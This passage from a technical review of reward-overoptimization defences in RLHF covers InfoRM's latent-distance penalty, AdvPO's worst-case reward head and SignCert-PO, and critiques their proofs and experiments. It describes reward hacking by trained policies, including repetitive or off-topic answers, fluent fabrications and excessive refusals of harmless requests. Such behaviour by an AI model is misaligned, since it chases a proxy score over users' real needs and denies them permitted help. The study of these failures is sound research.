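Sun and colleagues built the reward model on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used PPO to train a policy with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B, on prompts from Anthropic HH. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, compared the policy's responses with GPT-4o's. They tried three weights:

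- With λ = 0, the policy did about as well as one trained on a standard reward model, which reached its best win rate of 49.1% after 640 steps and then declined.
- With λ = 10, the win rate peaked at 54.7% after 960 steps.
- With λ = 50, the policy failed to explore and never settled on a stable strategy.

u lies between 0 and 1. With a weight of 50, a difference of 0.1 in overlap counts as much as 5 points of reward, so PPO mostly minimizes uncertainty.

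The sweep is coarse, and the best weight for overlap does not indicate the best radius for an elliptical width. The two measures can also differ in which responses they penalize. Two reward distributions with standard deviations of 1 overlap completely if their means are equal, but only by 0.14 if their means are 4 apart. A response with an extremely high score therefore gets a small overlap penalty, even though reward hacking tends to produce such scores. The elliptical width does not depend on the score. The general pattern probably still applies, in that a moderate penalty extends useful training and a heavy one prevents it.

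Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting a multiple of σ itself, which gave fewer useful steps and a lower win rate than overlap. But they swept weights only for overlap, and σ is on a different scale, so a better weight for σ might have closed some of the gap.

### A coefficient derived from the KL penalty

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, propose to derive the coefficient instead of tuning it. They treat the reward of a response as a random variable with distribution p and imagine an adversary who can replace p with a less favorable distribution Q. The adversary pays for the change at a rate of β per unit of KL divergence. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

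r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) } = −β log E_p[ e^(−r/β) ]

The adversary's best choice is to multiply p by e^(−r/β) and renormalize, which shifts probability towards low rewards. If p is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², this lowers the mean by σ²/β and leaves the variance alone. The KL divergence of the shifted distribution from the original is σ²/(2β²), so the adversary pays σ²/(2β). Adding that payment back gives

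r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β)

The penalty is now proportional to the variance, and the KL coefficient fixes its size. A tuned penalty on the standard deviation behaves quite differently:

| Standard deviation σ | b·σ with b = 1 | σ²/(2β) with β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 |

The variance penalty is smaller than the standard-deviation penalty when σ is below 2βb and larger when σ is above it. The two penalties correspond to different limits on the adversary. The derivation penalizes the adversary's KL divergence, which gives the variance penalty. If the KL divergence is instead capped at ε with no penalty below the cap, the adversary can shift the mean of a Gaussian by at most σ√(2ε). This gives a standard-deviation penalty with b = √(2ε), so tuning b amounts to choosing the maximum KL divergence.

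The uncertainty penalty still needs a coefficient. Hahami and colleagues say that they use the same β to restrain the policy and the adversary for simplicity, though the two restraints serve different purposes. More generally, the adversary's coefficient could be cβ, which makes the penalty σ²/(2cβ) and leaves c to be chosen. Tying the coefficients has some appeal, since a policy with more freedom to move probably needs more caution. But the penalty then grows without limit as β approaches zero, and Zhang and colleagues set β to exactly zero in their gold-reward tests.

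A fixed coefficient also requires σ to be accurate. If σ is twice its true value, the penalty is four times too large, and the coefficient can't be tuned to correct the error. The elliptical width is a standard deviation only in its Laplace form, which uses the matrix H that weights each comparison by the logistic slope. The penalty is then e′ H⁻¹ e / (2β), with no square root. Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation would also make the penalty the wrong size unless β were adjusted. For example, dividing every reward by 3 divides σ² by 9, which with the same β makes the penalty three times smaller relative to the reward.

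The Gaussian assumption can fail badly when β is small. Suppose a response's reward is equally likely to be 0 or 2, so its mean and variance are both 1. With β = 0.25, the exact formula gives an effective reward of 0.17, while the Gaussian formula gives −1, which is below the lowest possible reward of 0. Ensembles are particularly at risk because a few reward models may disagree sharply with the rest. The two formulas agree for a Laplace approximation, which is Gaussian by construction, but the approximation may not describe the true uncertainty.

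The derivation has an optimistic counterpart. One can read RLHF as Bayesian inference, with π₀ as the prior and e^(r/β) as the likelihood that a response is "optimal". If the reward is uncertain, the natural step is to average this likelihood over the possible rewards, which gives

r̃ = β log E_p[ e^(r/β) ]

For a Gaussian, this equals μ + σ²/(2β). The exponential weights high rewards more heavily than low ones, so uncertainty now adds a bonus. In the example with rewards of 0 and 2, the optimistic value is 1.83.

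So the same β and variance can justify either a penalty or a bonus. Ordinary expected-reward maximization supports neither, because the RLHF objective is linear in the reward and only the mean μ matters. The reason to subtract is that optimization selects for overestimated rewards, which is also why Hahami and colleagues recommend it. They ran no training experiments, so it is still unknown whether 1/(2β) works better than a tuned coefficient.

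### InfoRM and its latent penalty

Miao and colleagues ran the most extensive experiments with this form of penalty, but they changed the space in which uncertainty is measured. Their reward model, InfoRM, passes the language model's hidden state through an information bottleneck. An encoder turns each response into a Gaussian distribution over a short latent vector of 128 or 256 numbers. A small decoder network then turns a sample from that distribution into a reward.

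The training loss is the usual preference loss plus a penalty, which is a compression weight times the KL divergence between each response's latent distribution and a standard Gaussian. Retaining any detail in the latent vector increases the penalty, so training favors keeping only details that help predict preferences. The bottleneck should discard length, for example, since labelers may like detailed answers without liking long ones. Policies trained against InfoRM did write much shorter responses than policies trained against a standard reward model.

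An ordinary final embedding has many more dimensions, involves no sampling, and feeds into a linear head. The preference loss does not train the model to remove features that don't affect preferences, so a response can look unusual in this embedding space for reasons unrelated to its quality.

The IBL penalty is γ times the Mahalanobis distance between a response's latent vector and the latent vectors of the supervised model's responses. Miao and colleagues describe it as a distribution-level constraint, in contrast to the KL penalty, which compares token probabilities. However, it is still computed for each response and subtracted from that response's reward.

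They found that γ = 0.1 worked best. If the 128 latent numbers followed a standard Gaussian distribution, a typical response would lie about 11.3 from the center, and one response in a hundred would lie beyond 13. The penalties at those distances are 1.13 and 1.30, so ordinary variation lowers the reward only slightly. A response at a distance of 30 would lose 3 points.

### What the InfoRM experiments measured

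Miao and colleagues ran the experiments on Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned each model on ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared conversations. They trained the reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and ran PPO on equal numbers of prompts of each kind. The baselines were a standard reward model with and without a KL penalty, three kinds of reward-model ensemble, and WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models.

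GPT-4 compared pairs of responses in place of a gold reward, judging each pair twice with the order swapped. The test prompts came from AlpacaFarm (general instructions), PKU-SafeRLHF (safety-critical prompts) and held-out parts of Anthropic's two datasets.

This table gives the percentage of comparisons that InfoRM with IBL won against InfoRM alone, minus the percentage it lost:

| Model | Anthropic helpful | AlpacaFarm | Anthropic harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF |
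|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 4.0 | 1.0 | 22.9 | 23.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 5.0 | 3.9 | 25.7 | 25.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1 | 7.2 | 21.7 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.4 | 13.2 | 15.2 | 18.2 |

The penalty helped in every case, most of all on safety prompts, where performance with InfoRM alone still declined late in training, often because the policy refused harmless requests. On the other prompts, InfoRM alone had already removed visible hacking, so the penalty had less to correct. In a run with twice as many helpful prompts as harmless ones, which reduces hacking, the margins were only 2.3 points on helpful prompts and 8.7 on harmless ones. We would expect this pattern if the penalty targets reward hacking rather than improving responses in general.

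The pattern reversed against InfoRM with a KL penalty. On Llama3-8B, IBL won 62.4% of the comparisons on helpful prompts and lost 16.8%, but on harmless prompts it won 32.0% and lost 26.0%. The KL penalty seems to handle excessive refusals about as well as IBL does, but to limit the policy more on helpful prompts, where there is more room to improve. IBL's distance penalty lets the policy change its wording as long as the latent vector stays within the usual range.

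When neither model had a penalty, InfoRM's margin over the standard reward model was much larger, between 20 and 68 points. But the standard reward model is a weak baseline without a penalty, because policies trained with it deteriorate badly. When the standard model had a KL penalty, InfoRM without a penalty no longer always won. On harmless prompts with Qwen2.5-7B, it won 29.7% of the comparisons and lost 37.8%. InfoRM with IBL won more comparisons than it lost against the same KL-penalized baseline, though only narrowly on those prompts.

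Miao and colleagues also used the distance to decide when to stop training. They tracked the share of responses that their outlier test flagged, and stopped training a policy on the standard reward model as this share rose. That policy did better on AlpacaFarm and helpful prompts than one trained with a KL penalty, so some of the benefit of measuring uncertainty may not require changing the reward. Stopping this way still requires training an InfoRM model, however, because the distance comes from its latent space.

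### How GPT-4 identified hacked responses

The claim that distance reveals reward hacking depends on labels from GPT-4. Miao and colleagues gave it a prompt and a response and asked whether the response was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. One response they present as hacked answers a question about weird Christmas traditions and then adds several paragraphs of good wishes.

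GPT-4 did not see the rewards, so its labels mark faults that often accompany hacking, not cases where the reward exceeded the true quality. A supervised model also rarely produces repetition or drift, so it is not surprising that responses with these faults lie far from its usual ones. Using its three criteria, GPT-4 would probably miss fluent fabrications like those Wang and colleagues found.

GPT-4 supplied both the hacking labels and the win rates, so the two results are not fully independent. If GPT-4 gives especially low ratings to repetition and refusals, a penalty that removes them will do well on both measures. Most users would still rate the Christmas answer as GPT-4 did.

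On AlpacaFarm with Llama2-7B, Mahalanobis distance separated the flagged responses from the rest, whereas the two groups overlapped heavily under Euclidean distance and were hardly distinguishable under cosine distance. Dividing by the spread in each direction appears to matter, which mildly supports using an ellipsoid rather than a sphere.

### The claimed equivalence to pessimism

Miao and colleagues also argue that IBL is equivalent to pessimistic RL. Their proof starts from an ellipsoid of plausible reward heads based on the difference matrix and replaces that matrix with twice the matrix of the supervised model's responses. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives a penalty of the same form as the distance. The proof relies on several assumptions, some of which do not hold in their own experiments.

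In the proof, the reward is a dot product between a weight vector and the latent vector. InfoRM's decoder is a small neural network, so its reward need not be linear in the latent vector.

The proof assumes that every chosen and rejected response was sampled from the supervised model. In the experiments, the supervised models were trained on ShareGPT, but the comparisons came from Anthropic's datasets, whose responses were written by other language models.

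Expanding the difference matrix produces cross terms between the chosen and rejected latent vectors. These terms vanish on average if the two vectors are independent and have a mean of zero. The bottleneck pushes the mean towards zero, but two responses to the same prompt are not independent. What they share because of the prompt remains in the cross terms, so the proof understates the uncertainty in directions that vary from prompt to prompt.

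The proof begins with a single worst-case head for the whole policy, then moves the minimum inside the average so that each response gets its own worst-case head. This change can lower the objective's value but never raise it, so the two objectives are not equal in general, although the proof presents them as equal. IBL corresponds to the more cautious objective, which uses a separate head for each response.

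A smaller problem is the reference vector, which Miao and colleagues add at the end as the average latent vector of the supervised model's responses. The earlier step in the proof requires this average to be zero, in which case adding it changes nothing. The proof therefore gives reason to see IBL as related to pessimism, but it does not establish that the distance bounds the error in InfoRM's reward.

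### Separating the penalty from the bottleneck

The experiments isolate the effect of the bottleneck by comparing InfoRM with a standard reward model, with no penalty on either, and the added effect of the penalty by comparing InfoRM with and without IBL. The bottleneck also improves the reward model on its own. With Llama2-7B, it raised accuracy from 64.9% to 68.7% on RewardBench, which tests reward models on new kinds of comparisons, while accuracy on the original kinds hardly changed.

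Miao and colleagues left out the combination closest to the elliptical method, a standard reward model with a distance penalty. They argued that outliers in a standard model's embeddings do not reliably correspond to hacked responses. Their evidence is a two-dimensional t-SNE plot. This projection preserves which points are neighbors but distorts the distances between clusters, so it can't show whether a Mahalanobis distance in the full space would separate hacked responses from the rest.

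Ordinary embeddings may be good enough to be useful, since the sample-wise penalty that Zhang and colleagues built on them also produced a better policy than plain PPO. Running both penalties on both reward models would show how much the bottleneck contributes to the penalty's success.

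## Training against the worst plausible reward head

A sample-wise penalty scores each response with the plausible reward head that is worst for that response, even though the true head is a single vector shared by all responses. Adversarial policy optimization (AdvPO) instead finds the one plausible head that is worst for the policy as a whole and scores every response with it. Its average penalty is never larger than the sample-wise average, but it can penalize individual responses too little when their rewards are very uncertain.

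### The max-min objective

Zhang, Ton and colleagues, in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, the NeurIPS 2024 version of their paper, start from a search over every plausible setting of the reward model's weights. They call this search intractable, and with billions of weights to adjust after each change in the policy, it clearly is. AdvPO therefore freezes the embeddings and searches only over reward heads in the ellipsoid around the trained head φ̂:

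max over π, min over φ: E[ φ · e(x,y) ] − E[ φ · e(x,y_ref) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

subject to (φ − φ̂)′ M (φ − φ̂) ≤ b²

The first average runs over the policy's responses and the second over reference responses to the same prompts. The minimum is inside the maximum, so the worst-case head depends on the policy. A policy scores well only if it beats the references under every plausible head.

AdvPO still uses the single-embedding matrix as M, so it also misses uncertainty about features that are common in the training data but rarely differ between paired responses.

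### Finding the worst head

The KL penalty does not depend on the head, and the reward is linear in the embedding. The inner minimization therefore involves the policy only through one vector, the difference between its mean embedding and the references' mean embedding:

g = E[ e(x,y) ] − E[ e(x,y_ref) ]

The task is to make g · φ as small as possible without leaving the ellipsoid. A Lagrange multiplier ν puts a price on leaving it:

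L = g · φ + (ν/2) · [ (φ − φ̂)′ M (φ − φ̂) − b² ]

Setting the derivative with respect to φ to zero gives g + νM(φ − φ̂) = 0, so φ = φ̂ − (1/ν)M⁻¹g. A linear function reaches its minimum on the surface of the ellipsoid, where the constraint holds with equality. Substituting φ into the constraint gives g′M⁻¹g/ν² = b², and therefore ν = ‖g‖/b, where ‖g‖ = √(g′M⁻¹g) is the elliptical width of g. The worst head is

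φ_worst = φ̂ − (b/‖g‖) · M⁻¹g

Its dot product with g is g · φ̂ − b‖g‖, so the policy maximizes

g · φ̂ − b‖g‖ − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The whole penalty is the radius times the width of a single vector.

The worst head depends on the direction of g but not its length. If the policy moves twice as far from the references in the same direction, the estimated gain and the penalty both double. Without the KL penalty, a move is worthwhile only if its estimated gain per unit of width, g · φ̂/‖g‖, exceeds b.

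Once a direction passes the test, the uncertainty penalty never stops the policy from moving further in that direction. Only the KL penalty or the limits of what text can express will stop it. This is fine if the ellipsoid contains the true head, because the gain is then real. If b is too small and the true head lies outside the ellipsoid, AdvPO weakens the incentive to exploit the reward error but doesn't remove it.

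### An example with two responses

Suppose M is diagonal with entries 100 and 4, so the training data cover the first feature well and the second poorly. The trained head is (1, 1) and b is 0.5. The policy writes two responses equally often, whose embeddings differ from the reference by (10, 2) and (−10, 2). Their estimated rewards relative to the reference are 12 and −8.

The steps along the first feature cancel, so g = (0, 2). Then M⁻¹g = (0, 0.5) and ‖g‖ = 1, which makes the worst head

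(1, 1) − 0.5 · (0, 0.5) = (1, 0.75)

This head keeps the full weight on the first feature because lowering it would not reduce the policy's average reward. The entire radius goes toward changing the weight on the second feature. The responses now score 11.5 and −8.5, each 0.5 lower than before, and AdvPO's penalty is also 0.5.

A sample-wise penalty measured from the same reference is larger. Each response has a width of √(10²/100 + 2²/4) = √2, so each loses 0.71. The worst head is about (0.96, 0.82) for the first response and about (1.04, 0.82) for the second, which shifts the first feature's weight in opposite directions from its trained value. The two heads can't both be right, so adding up the separate worst cases overstates how bad the average could be.

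### How AdvPO runs inside PPO

The policy's gradient has to account for a head that itself depends on the policy. By Danskin's theorem, a standard result about optimizing against a minimum, the gradient is the same as if the worst head were a constant. AdvPO is therefore ordinary PPO with a reward head that changes from batch to batch:

1. Before training starts, compute M⁻¹ from the reward model's training embeddings.
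2. For each batch of prompts, let the policy write responses, and compute the final embeddings of these responses and of the references.
3. Estimate g and multiply it by M⁻¹ to get the worst head.
4. Give each response the corrected reward r(x,y) − (b/‖g‖) · e(x,y)′M⁻¹g, and subtract the corrected reward of the reference for the same prompt.
5. Rescale the result, add the KL penalty and update the policy with PPO.

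The reference's reward is the same for every response to a prompt, so subtracting it in step 4 cannot favor one response over another. The references influence the policy mainly through g.

AdvPO has to multiply by M⁻¹ only once per batch, rather than once per response. But the reward model also has to process the reference responses, and Ono and colleagues measured slower training steps than with plain reinforcement learning.

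Zhang and colleagues define g as an average over everything the policy writes, but they don't say how to estimate it. The obvious estimate is the average over the current batch, which held 64 examples in their experiments. If a typical response lies a distance w from the policy's mean, that estimate will be off by about w/8. The error matters most when the policy is still close to the references, because g is then small and noise can determine the estimate's direction. Using references for the same prompts helps, since whatever a prompt contributes to both embeddings cancels.

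Batch size also affects how pessimistic AdvPO is. With a batch of one, g is the single response's difference from its reference, so AdvPO becomes a sample-wise penalty. Averaging g over several recent batches would reduce the noise, but the worst head would then lag behind the policy. Ono and colleagues found no public code for AdvPO and wrote their own, so their version may differ from the original in how it averages g.

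**Rescaling.** Zhang and colleagues rescale the rewards to restore their original running mean, which can overcorrect. In the two-response example, the uncertainty correction lowers the mean reward from 2 to 1.5 but leaves the gap between the responses at 20, so it does not weaken the learning signal. Multiplying the rewards by 4/3 to restore the mean widens the gap to 26.7 and strengthens the push towards the first response.

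**Choosing b.** Zhang and colleagues tried four values of B = b², corresponding to radii b of 1, 2.2, 3.2 and 3.9. With the largest, a move away from the references needs an estimated gain of almost four units of reward per unit of width. The right value depends on the scale of the rewards, so a B that works for one reward model may be wrong for another. If a reward model's head were twice as long, all estimated gains would double while the widths stayed the same, so b would have to double and B would have to quadruple.

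In the experiments with human preferences, Zhang and colleagues chose the plain PPO checkpoint with the highest validation reward. For AdvPO, they also required that uncertainty not keep rising. Because the validation reward is a proxy, selecting on it alone tends to pick an overoptimized checkpoint. Some of AdvPO's advantage in those experiments may therefore come from this difference in selection.

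### Is a shared head less conservative?

Zhang and colleagues prove a lemma that AdvPO uses uncertainty less conservatively than a sample-wise penalty. The proof rests on the triangle inequality: the length of an average is never greater than the average of the lengths. Applied to widths, this gives

b · ‖ E[ e(x,y) − e(x,y_ref) ] ‖ ≤ b · E[ ‖ e(x,y) − e(x,y_ref) ‖ ]

The left side is AdvPO's penalty and the right side is the average sample-wise penalty. In the example they are 0.5 and 0.71. The two are equal only when all responses differ from their references in the same direction.

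The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a stronger result that holds for each response separately. AdvPO's correction to a response, relative to its reference, is b · (e − e_ref)′M⁻¹g/‖g‖. The size of this correction is at most b times the response's width, so AdvPO never changes a response's reward, relative to its reference, by more than the sample-wise penalty would.

However, the lemma compares penalties with the same radius and the same references, and neither condition held in the experiments. Zhang and colleagues tested a sample-wise method that used the width of the raw embedding, without a reference. If M is the identity, a response at (1, 0) has a raw width of 1 but a width of 2 when measured from a reference at (−1, 0). In such a case, AdvPO could be more conservative than the sample-wise method.

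A smaller penalty is not an advantage in itself, since a developer can always choose a smaller radius. In the example, reducing b from 0.5 to 0.35 would bring the sample-wise penalty down to 0.5 as well. The lemma shows that AdvPO's penalty is smaller but doesn't show that AdvPO produces a better policy, although Zhang and colleagues' original experiments favored it over the sample-wise method.

The important difference between the methods is which responses they penalize. If the two responses in the example move out to (100, 2) and (−100, 2), each now has a sample-wise penalty of 5.0. AdvPO's penalty is still 0.5, because the first coordinates cancel and g is still (0, 2).

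If only the policy's average reward matters, it is correct to ignore reward errors that cancel across responses. Suppose the first feature is 100 for one response and −100 for another, and its true weight is 0.95 instead of the estimated 1. The first response is then worth 5 less than estimated and the second is worth 5 more, so their average is unchanged. A user who receives only one of these responses may still care about the error.

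PPO also compares responses with one another, and it will make the response at (100, 2) more common because its estimated reward is high. This weakens the cancellation. When that response makes up 60% of the policy's output, g is (20, 2) and the penalty is 1.1. At 100%, the penalty reaches 5.0, matching the sample-wise penalty. AdvPO therefore penalizes this kind of exploitation late, after the policy has begun to shift.

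Cancellation between prompts could last longer. A policy might overdo some feature on recipe questions and underdo it on legal questions, so the average stays near zero throughout training. This is less likely because a single head scores both kinds of question, so optimization usually pushes a given feature the same way in each. It could still happen if the two kinds offer different ways to earn a high score.

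### What the reference responses do

Without references, g would be the policy's mean embedding, which includes the features that all reasonable answers share, and the worst head would wrongly be aimed partly at those features. In the example, suppose the reference embedding is (30, 0), which puts the two responses at (40, 2) and (20, 2). Their mean is (30, 2), whose width is 3.2.

| | With references | Without references |
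|---|---|---|
| Vector under attack | (0, 2) | (30, 2) |
| Worst head | (1, 0.75) | (0.95, 0.92) |
| Total penalty | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Reduction in the estimated gain over the reference | 0.5 | 0.16 |

Leaving out the references triples the total penalty but weakens the protection against the change the policy has actually made, because most of the worst head's allowed deviation goes to the first feature, where the policy's average matches the reference's.

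Zhang and colleagues give a different argument for references. They insert the worst head into the objective with and without references and compare the results. With references, the objective gains an extra term, (b/‖g‖) · ē′M⁻¹z, where ē is the policy's mean embedding and z is the references' mean embedding. They interpret this term as a pull towards the references that keeps AdvPO from being "overly or wrongly pessimistic". They say the pull helps if the references are reasonably good, meaning that their average true reward is positive (z · φ* > 0).

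This condition is difficult to interpret, because adding a constant to every reward could make it true or false without changing any preference. It also isn't sufficient, because the extra term rewards movement along M⁻¹z rather than along z, and the two can have opposite effects on the true reward. With the M of the example, a true head of (1, 1) and references at (10, −1), the references have a true reward of 9, but M⁻¹z is (0.1, −0.25), and moving by that vector lowers the true reward by 0.15.

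A better argument for references does not need the condition. A policy that reproduces the references has g = 0, so its estimated gain and its penalty are both zero. If β is zero, the best policy under AdvPO's objective must score at least zero, so it matches or beats the references even under the worst plausible head. If the true head lies in the ellipsoid, the policy is therefore at least as good as the references on average. Good references are valuable because they raise this guaranteed minimum. Xiong and colleagues' guarantee for a single averaged width has the same basis.

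When β is positive, the guarantee also depends on where the references come from. Zhang and colleagues allow any acceptable answers, such as responses that annotators liked or responses from the supervised model. Reproducing the supervised model's responses requires no KL divergence, so the guarantee is unchanged. Reproducing human-written answers may require a large KL divergence, and the floor falls by β times that divergence. Human answers may be better, but they probably also differ in style from model-written ones, and g then includes that difference from the first step. In their gold-reward tests, which had no KL penalty, Zhang and colleagues used the dataset's preferred response to each prompt as the reference.

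References cannot come from the current policy, though. Some reinforcement-learning methods compare each response with the average of the policy's other responses to the same prompt. Ono and colleagues point out that these differences add up to zero under every reward head. This would make g zero, so the penalty from a shared worst head would vanish.

### The objection to a shared adversary

Ono and colleagues object that a single worst head cannot distinguish reliable responses from unreliable ones. They analyze a simpler version of the problem, with a sphere of radius ε in place of the ellipsoid and no references. The penalty subtracted from the objective is then ε times the Euclidean length of the policy's mean embedding. Because the gradient of this penalty has the same direction for all responses, they conclude that a response with a very certain ranking receives the same penalty as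 one whose ranking a small change in the reward model could reverse.

The conclusion is too strong. AdvPO's correction is the dot product of a response's embedding with the vector (b/‖g‖)M⁻¹g. All responses share that vector but have different embeddings, so their corrections differ. They also differ with a sphere, and the formula that Ono and colleagues use in their own toy experiment gives each response a different correction.

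A narrower version of the objection holds. AdvPO's correction depends on how far a response goes in the direction the policy as a whole has moved, not on how uncertain that response's own reward is. The table compares the two for several responses, measured from the reference, with g fixed at (0, 2) as in the example.

| Response | Estimated reward | Sample-wise penalty | AdvPO correction |
|---|---|---|---|
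| (10, 2) | 12 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| (0, 6) | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| (100, 0) | 100 | 5.0 | 0 |
| (0, −2) | −2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The worst head in AdvPO puts less weight on the second feature, which lowers a response's reward in proportion to how much of that feature it has. The response at (100, 0) has none, so its reward doesn't change, even though it is by far the most uncertain. The response at (0, −2) has a negative amount, so its reward goes up.

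AdvPO's correction does grow if the policy starts to favor the response at (100, 0). If that response makes up a tenth of the output and the original two share the rest, g becomes (10, 1.8) and the correction rises from 0 to 3.7. A sample-wise penalty would have been 5.0 the first time the response appeared. AdvPO is therefore weakest against exploits that are still rare, and against exploits of many different kinds that cancel in the average.

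Ono and colleagues tested their objection in a toy problem with eight possible responses and six features. Three of the features have a weight of 1.0 in both the proxy and the true reward. The other three have a weight of 0.4 in the proxy reward and −0.1 in the true reward. The two responses that use only these misjudged features have the highest proxy rewards, and plain training converged on them. The shared penalty, at the best of 20 strengths, only partly reduced this hacking. Ono and colleagues' own method reached the highest true reward.

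The shared penalty in the toy problem uses a sphere and no references, so the problem does not test AdvPO itself. A sphere spreads the worst head's deviation over all six features. If the training data covered the three misjudged features poorly, AdvPO's ellipsoid would be longest in those directions, and the worst head could deviate mostly along them.

Ono and colleagues also write that Zhang and colleagues observed excessive pessimism when they allowed uncertainty in all of the reward model's weights. But Zhang and colleagues dismiss that version as intractable and report no experiment with it, so the claimed observation is not evidence for the objection.

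### SignCert-PO

Ono and colleagues' alternative, Sign-Certified Policy Optimization (SignCert-PO), gives each response its own adversary. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, usually eight. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage A over the group's average is positive, and less likely if A is negative. To flip that sign, the reward head would have to move a distance Δ = |A|/‖e − ē‖, where ē is now the group's mean embedding and ‖·‖ is the Euclidean norm. SignCert-PO multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. A response with Δ = 4ε keeps three quarters of its advantage, one with Δ = ε has no effect on the policy, and one with Δ = ε/2 has its advantage reversed. The method sets ε for each batch to a chosen quantile of the distances, so choosing the 0.4 quantile reverses the advantages of about 40% of the responses. SignCert-PO requires only the reward head and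 the embeddings of the current responses, not the reward model's training data.

SignCert-PO shrinks both positive and negative advantages, so it discourages an uncertain low-scoring response less. This is not pessimism in the usual sense, where an uncertainty penalty lowers every uncertain reward and so discourages such a response even more.

Not using the training data also has a drawback, since Δ does not reflect which features the data cover. In the earlier example, the two responses each differ from their average by 10 along the well-covered first feature, and both have Δ = 1. Δ would still be 1 if they differed by 10 along the poorly covered second feature instead.

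SignCert-PO outscored AdvPO in all six settings Ono and colleagues tested, but a further experiment casts doubt on whether measuring each response's uncertainty is the main reason. The responses with the lowest weights mostly had small advantages, while their distance from the group's mean embedding varied much less. When Ono and colleagues based the weights on the size of the advantage alone, the policy's summaries beat human-written ones 54.3% of the time under the gold model, compared with 60.0% for the full method and 21.0% for plain training. Giving less weight to responses with small advantages therefore produced most of the improvement in that setting, without any measure of where an embedding lies.

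## What the 2024 experiments found

Zhang and colleagues tested the elliptical width and AdvPO in two ways. In a gold-reward test, they used a larger model in place of human judgment, which gave every response a known "true" score. In a practical test, they trained the reward models on real human preferences, and GPT-4 and human annotators compared the final policies. The preprint and the NeurIPS version of the paper describe the same experiments, but they differ on one important result, and some of the most informative comparisons appear only in the preprint.

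### How the gold-reward test worked

The policies and proxy reward models started from Llama with 7 billion parameters, and the gold models had 13 billion. Zhang and colleagues split the preference data in both Anthropic HH and TL;DR, using half for reward modeling and half for training policies. They trained each gold model on the human labels in the reward-modeling half, then used it to relabel the same pairs, sampling each winner with the Bradley–Terry probability. They also mislabeled 30% of the pairs. Proxies trained on these labels reached an accuracy of 69% on HH and 76% on TL;DR.

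The 76% is puzzling because, if 30% of the validation labels were also reversed, even a perfect copy of the gold model would match at most 70% of them. Either the validation labels were cleaner than the training labels, or "mislabeled" pairs received a random label, which is right half the time. These explanations have different implications for how bad the proxies were, and so for how much overoptimization to expect.

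The gold model is also unusually close to the proxy. It is less than twice as large and was trained on the same pairs of responses, so both models have to extrapolate when a response is unlike those pairs. For such responses, the test may largely measure how differently the two models extrapolate.

PPO and AdvPO each ran for 1,500 steps with a batch size of 64. Zhang and colleagues set the KL coefficient to zero to cause the most severe overoptimization. AdvPO used the dataset's preferred response to each prompt as its reference.

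### Does the width grow with the reward error?

Every 10 steps of PPO training, the experimenters saved the policy's responses and computed their gold reward, proxy reward and elliptical width. The width rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward grew. They repeated this with policies and proxies of 3 billion parameters and saw the same pattern.

In the preprint, the only evidence for this is in graphs. The NeurIPS version adds Pearson correlations between the width and the reward gap, which are 0.984 on HH and 0.994 on TL;DR.

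Correlations this high almost certainly describe averages over many responses, since individual responses would be much noisier. Two averages that both rise during training will correlate strongly even if they are otherwise unrelated. For example, if one quantity grows in proportion to the number of steps and another in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, their correlation is 0.98.

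The width seems to reflect more than the number of training steps. On TL;DR it stayed low early in training, while proxy and gold reward still agreed, and the uncertainty from an ensemble of smaller reward models did not track the gap between the two rewards on that dataset. The width therefore looks useful for detecting that a run is going wrong. A sample-wise penalty, however, needs the width to be larger for overrated responses than for others written at the same step. A correlation computed within single steps would test this, but Zhang and colleagues do not report one.

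The proxy and gold scores also may not share a zero or a scale. Gao and colleagues corrected for this by shifting every reward model so that the initial policy averaged 0, normalizing the gold scores and recalibrating the proxies. Zhang and colleagues describe no such step, and their noisy labels would compress the proxy's scale. Suppose the gold model scores one response 3 points above another, so that its labels favor that response 95% of the time. If 30% of the labels are then reversed, that share falls to 68%, and a proxy that fits the labels perfectly learns a gap of about 0.76 points. The raw difference between the proxy and gold scores therefore mixes error with a difference in units.

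### PPO and AdvPO under the gold reward

On both datasets, PPO's proxy reward rose strongly, while its gold reward rose and then fell. AdvPO kept a high gold reward and had a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy. The average uncertainty of AdvPO's responses remained stable, while that of PPO's responses increased significantly.

Zhang and colleagues report these results only as curves, with no table of peak or final gold rewards. They don't say whether AdvPO finished above the highest gold reward that PPO reached during training. That comparison matters most because it tests AdvPO against stopping PPO early. Finishing above PPO's final reward is much easier, since PPO's gold reward has by then been falling for hundreds of steps.

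Setting the KL coefficient to zero makes the baseline even weaker. The usual KL penalty, which acted like early stopping in Gao and colleagues' experiments, would probably have reduced PPO's decline. The test supports the claim that AdvPO can prevent a collapse when nothing else restrains the policy, but it doesn't show that AdvPO works better than the usual KL penalty.

AdvPO's smaller KL divergence is not an advantage in itself, because a policy that learns more slowly or stops sooner also stays close to where it started. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare how much optimization different algorithms have done. A policy can change in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward, and a small, targeted change can have a large effect. Their warning came from comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n, which looked much more alike when plotted against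 proxy reward. AdvPO and PPO share an algorithm, so plotting their gold rewards against KL divergence is more reasonable, but a plot against the ordinary proxy reward would be a useful second check.

The gold-reward test also left out the sample-wise penalty and any version of PPO with reference responses. AdvPO used both an adversary and reference responses, while PPO used neither, so the separate effect of each can't be determined from the curves.

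### The practical test

For the practical test, Zhang and colleagues trained the reward models on the original human labels, set the KL coefficient to 0.05, and used half the learning rate of the gold-reward test. They then compared policies on 200 randomly chosen HH prompts and 100 TL;DR prompts.

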